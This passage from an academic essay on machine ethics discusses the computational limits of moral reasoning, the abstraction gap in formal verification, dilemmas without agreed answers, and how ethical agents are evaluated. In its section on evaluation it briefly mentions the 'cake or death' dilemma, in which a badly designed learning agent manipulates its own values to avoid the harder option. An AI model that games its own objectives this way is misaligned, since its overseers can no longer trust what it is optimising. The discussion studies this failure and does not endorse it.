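With a million candidate rules, an error rate of 5 percent and a 1 percent chance of failure, about 370 examples are enough. But the formula assumes that the examples have correct labels and resemble the cases the learner will meet later. It also doesn't give the time needed to find a rule that fits them.

An agent that cannot find the best answer could accept an approximate one. Some algorithms find an answer within a guaranteed distance of the best in polynomial time, but that distance may be large. If the best plan is worth 100 and the approximate one 50, somebody has to make a moral decision about whether 50 is good enough. For networks of causes, even approximation is NP-hard in general. Designers can make the calculation fast by simplifying the network to a chain, in which each event has only one direct cause, but the chain may leave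 out causes that matter.

Fixed rules are another way to save time. A robot that follows "never push anyone" only needs to predict whether an act is a push. Stenseke points out that somebody still had to work out or learn the rule, and that an agent that follows it without further thought may miss a better option.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is right if a perfect machine must find the best answer to every problem, but no human could do that either. The results still allow small problems to be solved quickly. The aircraft compares three or four plans, and the insulin planner needed only a fraction of a second. Stenseke also notes that classical utilitarians such as Bentham and Mill offered their principle as a standard for judging acts, not as a procedure to run before each one. The results therefore matter most to anyone hoping to scale these methods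 up to an agent that handles every kind of situation.

### Symbols and the world

A proof that an agent chooses correctly in every state of a model is about symbols such as "road empty". Whether it protects anyone depends on abstraction, the mapping $\alpha$ from a real situation $w$ to the symbols the program reasons with. The proof covers what the agent chooses given the description $\alpha(w)$. To conclude anything about what the agent does in $w$, one must also know that $\alpha(w)$ is true of $w$ and that the machine carries out the choice as the model assumes.

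Jilk illustrates this with an extreme case. A machine contains a small program that outputs "good" or "bad" to indicate which kind of act it will choose. The developers make the program output "good" every time, and they can easily prove that it does. But the rest of the machine determines what happens, so they have proved only that the machine has good intentions. Jilk thinks that systems that reason about abstract beliefs and goals, as Ethan does, have a milder form of this problem. Their symbols have meaning, but the verification leaves out perception and action.

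Most of the ten cases have a failure of this kind. A planner labels a road empty when a cyclist is on it, a care robot mistakes a voice on television for the patient's, and a killing is treated as the destruction of a collection of cells. In each of these cases, the person could die even if the reasoning were flawless.

Better sensors would help with the cyclist but not with the collection of cells. Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor data into statements, and that a programmer has to restrict each moral term to one interpretation, although its meaning varies with context. Choosing one interpretation causes few problems for "too warm" but is much harder for "harm" or "dignity". Jilk considers a machine with the rule "never kill a human". If its designers define killing by a list of weapons and poisons, the list will be incomplete. If they define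 it as causing a death, they must then define "cause", which is difficult, as the example of the two factories that polluted one lake shows.

If a robot makes 200 decisions a day and describes the situation incorrectly in 1 percent of them, the proof guarantees nothing about an average of two decisions a day.

Supporters of verification can reply that it narrows the search for errors. Nallur explains that once people have proved a property, any deviation from it must be an engineering mistake, which they can correct. If the aircraft hit the cyclist, investigators could rule out the choice of plan and examine the labels. This helps after an accident, but before deployment engineers have to test perception separately, and Charisi and colleagues recommend methods that systematically cover a wide range of practical situations. Such tests give error rates, so confidence in the whole machine can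 be no greater than confidence in its perception.

Jilk wants researchers to stop using words like "ensure" and "prove" about the safety of general artificial intelligence, but accepts that abstract verification can be useful for machines in narrow, regulated settings. This division seems fair, as long as anyone who reports a proof also states which descriptions they assumed to be accurate.

### Dilemmas without an agreed answer

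Even a perfect description of a situation may not determine what a machine ought to do. Dennis and Fisher observe that people disagree about the trolley problem, and that small changes to the scenario change their answers. If a case has no agreed answer, nobody can verify that a program gets it right.

Some researchers would forbid machines to act on their own in such cases. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that not acting is also a morally significant choice, as when an automated house does nothing during a fire. They also think dilemmas matter less than their fame suggests. Few people ever face a runaway trolley, and in many areas experts and the public largely agree on how to behave, so designers can keep machines to ordinary tasks. But an ordinary task can still lead to an emergency, as when a robot carrying a package passes someone who is drowning.

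Dennis and Fisher identify two kinds of property that researchers can check despite these disagreements:

- The program applies its ethical theory correctly. For example, it always chooses the least unethical option according to its own ranking. People who reject the ranking can still accept the proof.
- The designers chose the right rules, as far as specific scenarios can reveal. For example, the house always attempts an evacuation in a fire.

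Checking whether a program follows its moral rules is like verification, and checking whether the rules themselves are right is like validation. In the trolley case, a proof could show that a program follows the doctrine of double effect, but no scenario test could show that its verdicts are right, because people disagree about them.

Researchers could also test programs against requirements that any reasonable answer should meet. For example, if an act becomes more likely to save a life and nothing else changes, the program must not switch from permitting it to forbidding it. The insulin planner can violate this requirement by forbidding a theft because it has become more likely to save Hal. We can see that this is backwards without knowing whether the theft is right. Similarly, a verdict about playing tennis at ten should not depend on whether the programmer writes the hour as a name or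 as part of the action.

### How researchers have evaluated their systems

Most machines in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues had no formal evaluation. The survey includes several of the frameworks in the table. It lists example scenarios as the evaluation for the judgement process of Cointe and colleagues, model checking for two systems by Dennis and colleagues, and no evaluation for HERA. It lists a logical proof for Mermet and Simon's method, although they never ran a prover on the agent with the excuse. "Proof" in such a survey can therefore mean anything from a finished verification to a method for carrying one out.

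Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks in the field and few data sets. Some researchers tested their machines against the law, which avoids choosing between expert and public opinion. But the law doesn't cover most everyday morality. For example, lying is legal in most contexts, but people would be outraged if a supposedly moral machine constantly deceived them.

Many researchers use dilemmas because they lack benchmarks. Besides the trolley and the care robot's lie, Nallur lists two that recur. In the "burning room", a robot must decide whether to risk destruction to save an object without knowing how much its owner values it. In "cake or death", a robot is unsure whether it ought to bake people a cake or kill them. This dilemma illustrates that a badly designed learning agent may manipulate its own values to avoid the harder option.

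Nallur says that engineers regard dilemmas as a neutral and objective test. Dilemmas are useful for finding bugs. In one robot Nallur describes, a typo could reverse the priorities, much like the inverted ranks in the aircraft's runway listing, and a single dilemma might expose the error. But a dilemma with no agreed answer can show only that a machine gives the answer its designers expected, not that the machine is ethical.

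Few systems have been tested with their intended users. Of the ten that Nallur compares in detail, three had user studies. HERA is one of the three, but Tolmeijer and colleagues recorded no evaluation for it, so the surveys differ on what counts as an evaluation.

More recent tests are larger, but in some, such as those of the rehabilitation robot, the expected answers came from the rules being tested. Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend collecting typical cases from one field, such as medicine, with answers that experts in that field agree on. Researchers would have to change how they work to use these cases, because almost three quarters of the machines in the survey were not designed for any particular field.

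### The objection that morality cannot be codified

Many philosophers doubt that any set of rules could capture morality. Moral rules have exceptions, the exceptions have exceptions, and which ones apply depends on details nobody can list in advance. For instance, a statement's falsity is usually a reason not to make it, but not when bluffing in poker. Particularists conclude that good judgement doesn't consist in applying general principles. Stenseke quotes Aristotle's related view that practical wisdom concerns particulars, which people learn through experience. If this is right, a programmer who writes down moral rules will always leave something out. Nallur makes a similar point about engineering, that an agent with rules fixed in advance will struggle in situations its designer did not foresee.

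A machine with a limited job doesn't need a complete moral theory. Charisi and colleagues suggest that philosophers develop a minimal theory, containing only the judgements that a certain class of machines needs. For example, a robot that reminds people to eat doesn't need to make moral judgements about poker. Its designers can add exceptions as they discover them, and if stakeholders cannot agree on the rules, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the robot.

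This reply is convincing for routine work, but somebody or something has to notice when the robot's situation is no longer routine. The medicine robot that leaves a collapsed patient alone has a good rule for ordinary visits. A rule for recognising unusual situations would face the same objection, because nobody can list those situations in advance either. A human supervisor could handle some of them, if the robot can reach the supervisor in time.

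A program could also learn from examples instead of following written rules. This may bring it closer to Aristotle's picture, but it would lose much of the formal frameworks' appeal, because people could no longer read the rules or easily prove anything about them.

### The objection that following rules is not moral agency

Others object that even a machine with the right rules would not be moral. In Kenneth Himma's account, which Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, a moral agent makes free choices, deliberates about what it ought to do, and understands and applies moral rules. Himma also thinks a moral agent must be conscious. Müller (2021) presents a dilemma in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. A machine may qualify as "having an ethics" in a weak sense without any reflection, but people would not normally consider that enough, and there may currently be no machines that have an ethics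 in a strong sense.

The frameworks can accept the weak sense because their purpose is to prevent harm to patients and passengers, and a proof that a robot stays out of a room is equally useful whether or not the robot understands why it should. Charisi and colleagues add that moral agency may be a matter of degree, in which case a machine could have some of the relevant abilities but not others.

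This reply is enough for the aircraft, where "least unethical" describes a plan, but it works less well for the judging agents, which call one another unethical, and for the definitions that assign responsibility. If two drones collide and a program finds drone A responsible, this can mean that A had the power to prevent the collision, but A can't be blamed or made to pay compensation, so people still have to decide which human or organisation answers for what A did. Müller notes that people already divide responsibility for ordinary cars among the manufacturer, the driver, the mechanic and the authorities that maintain the roads.
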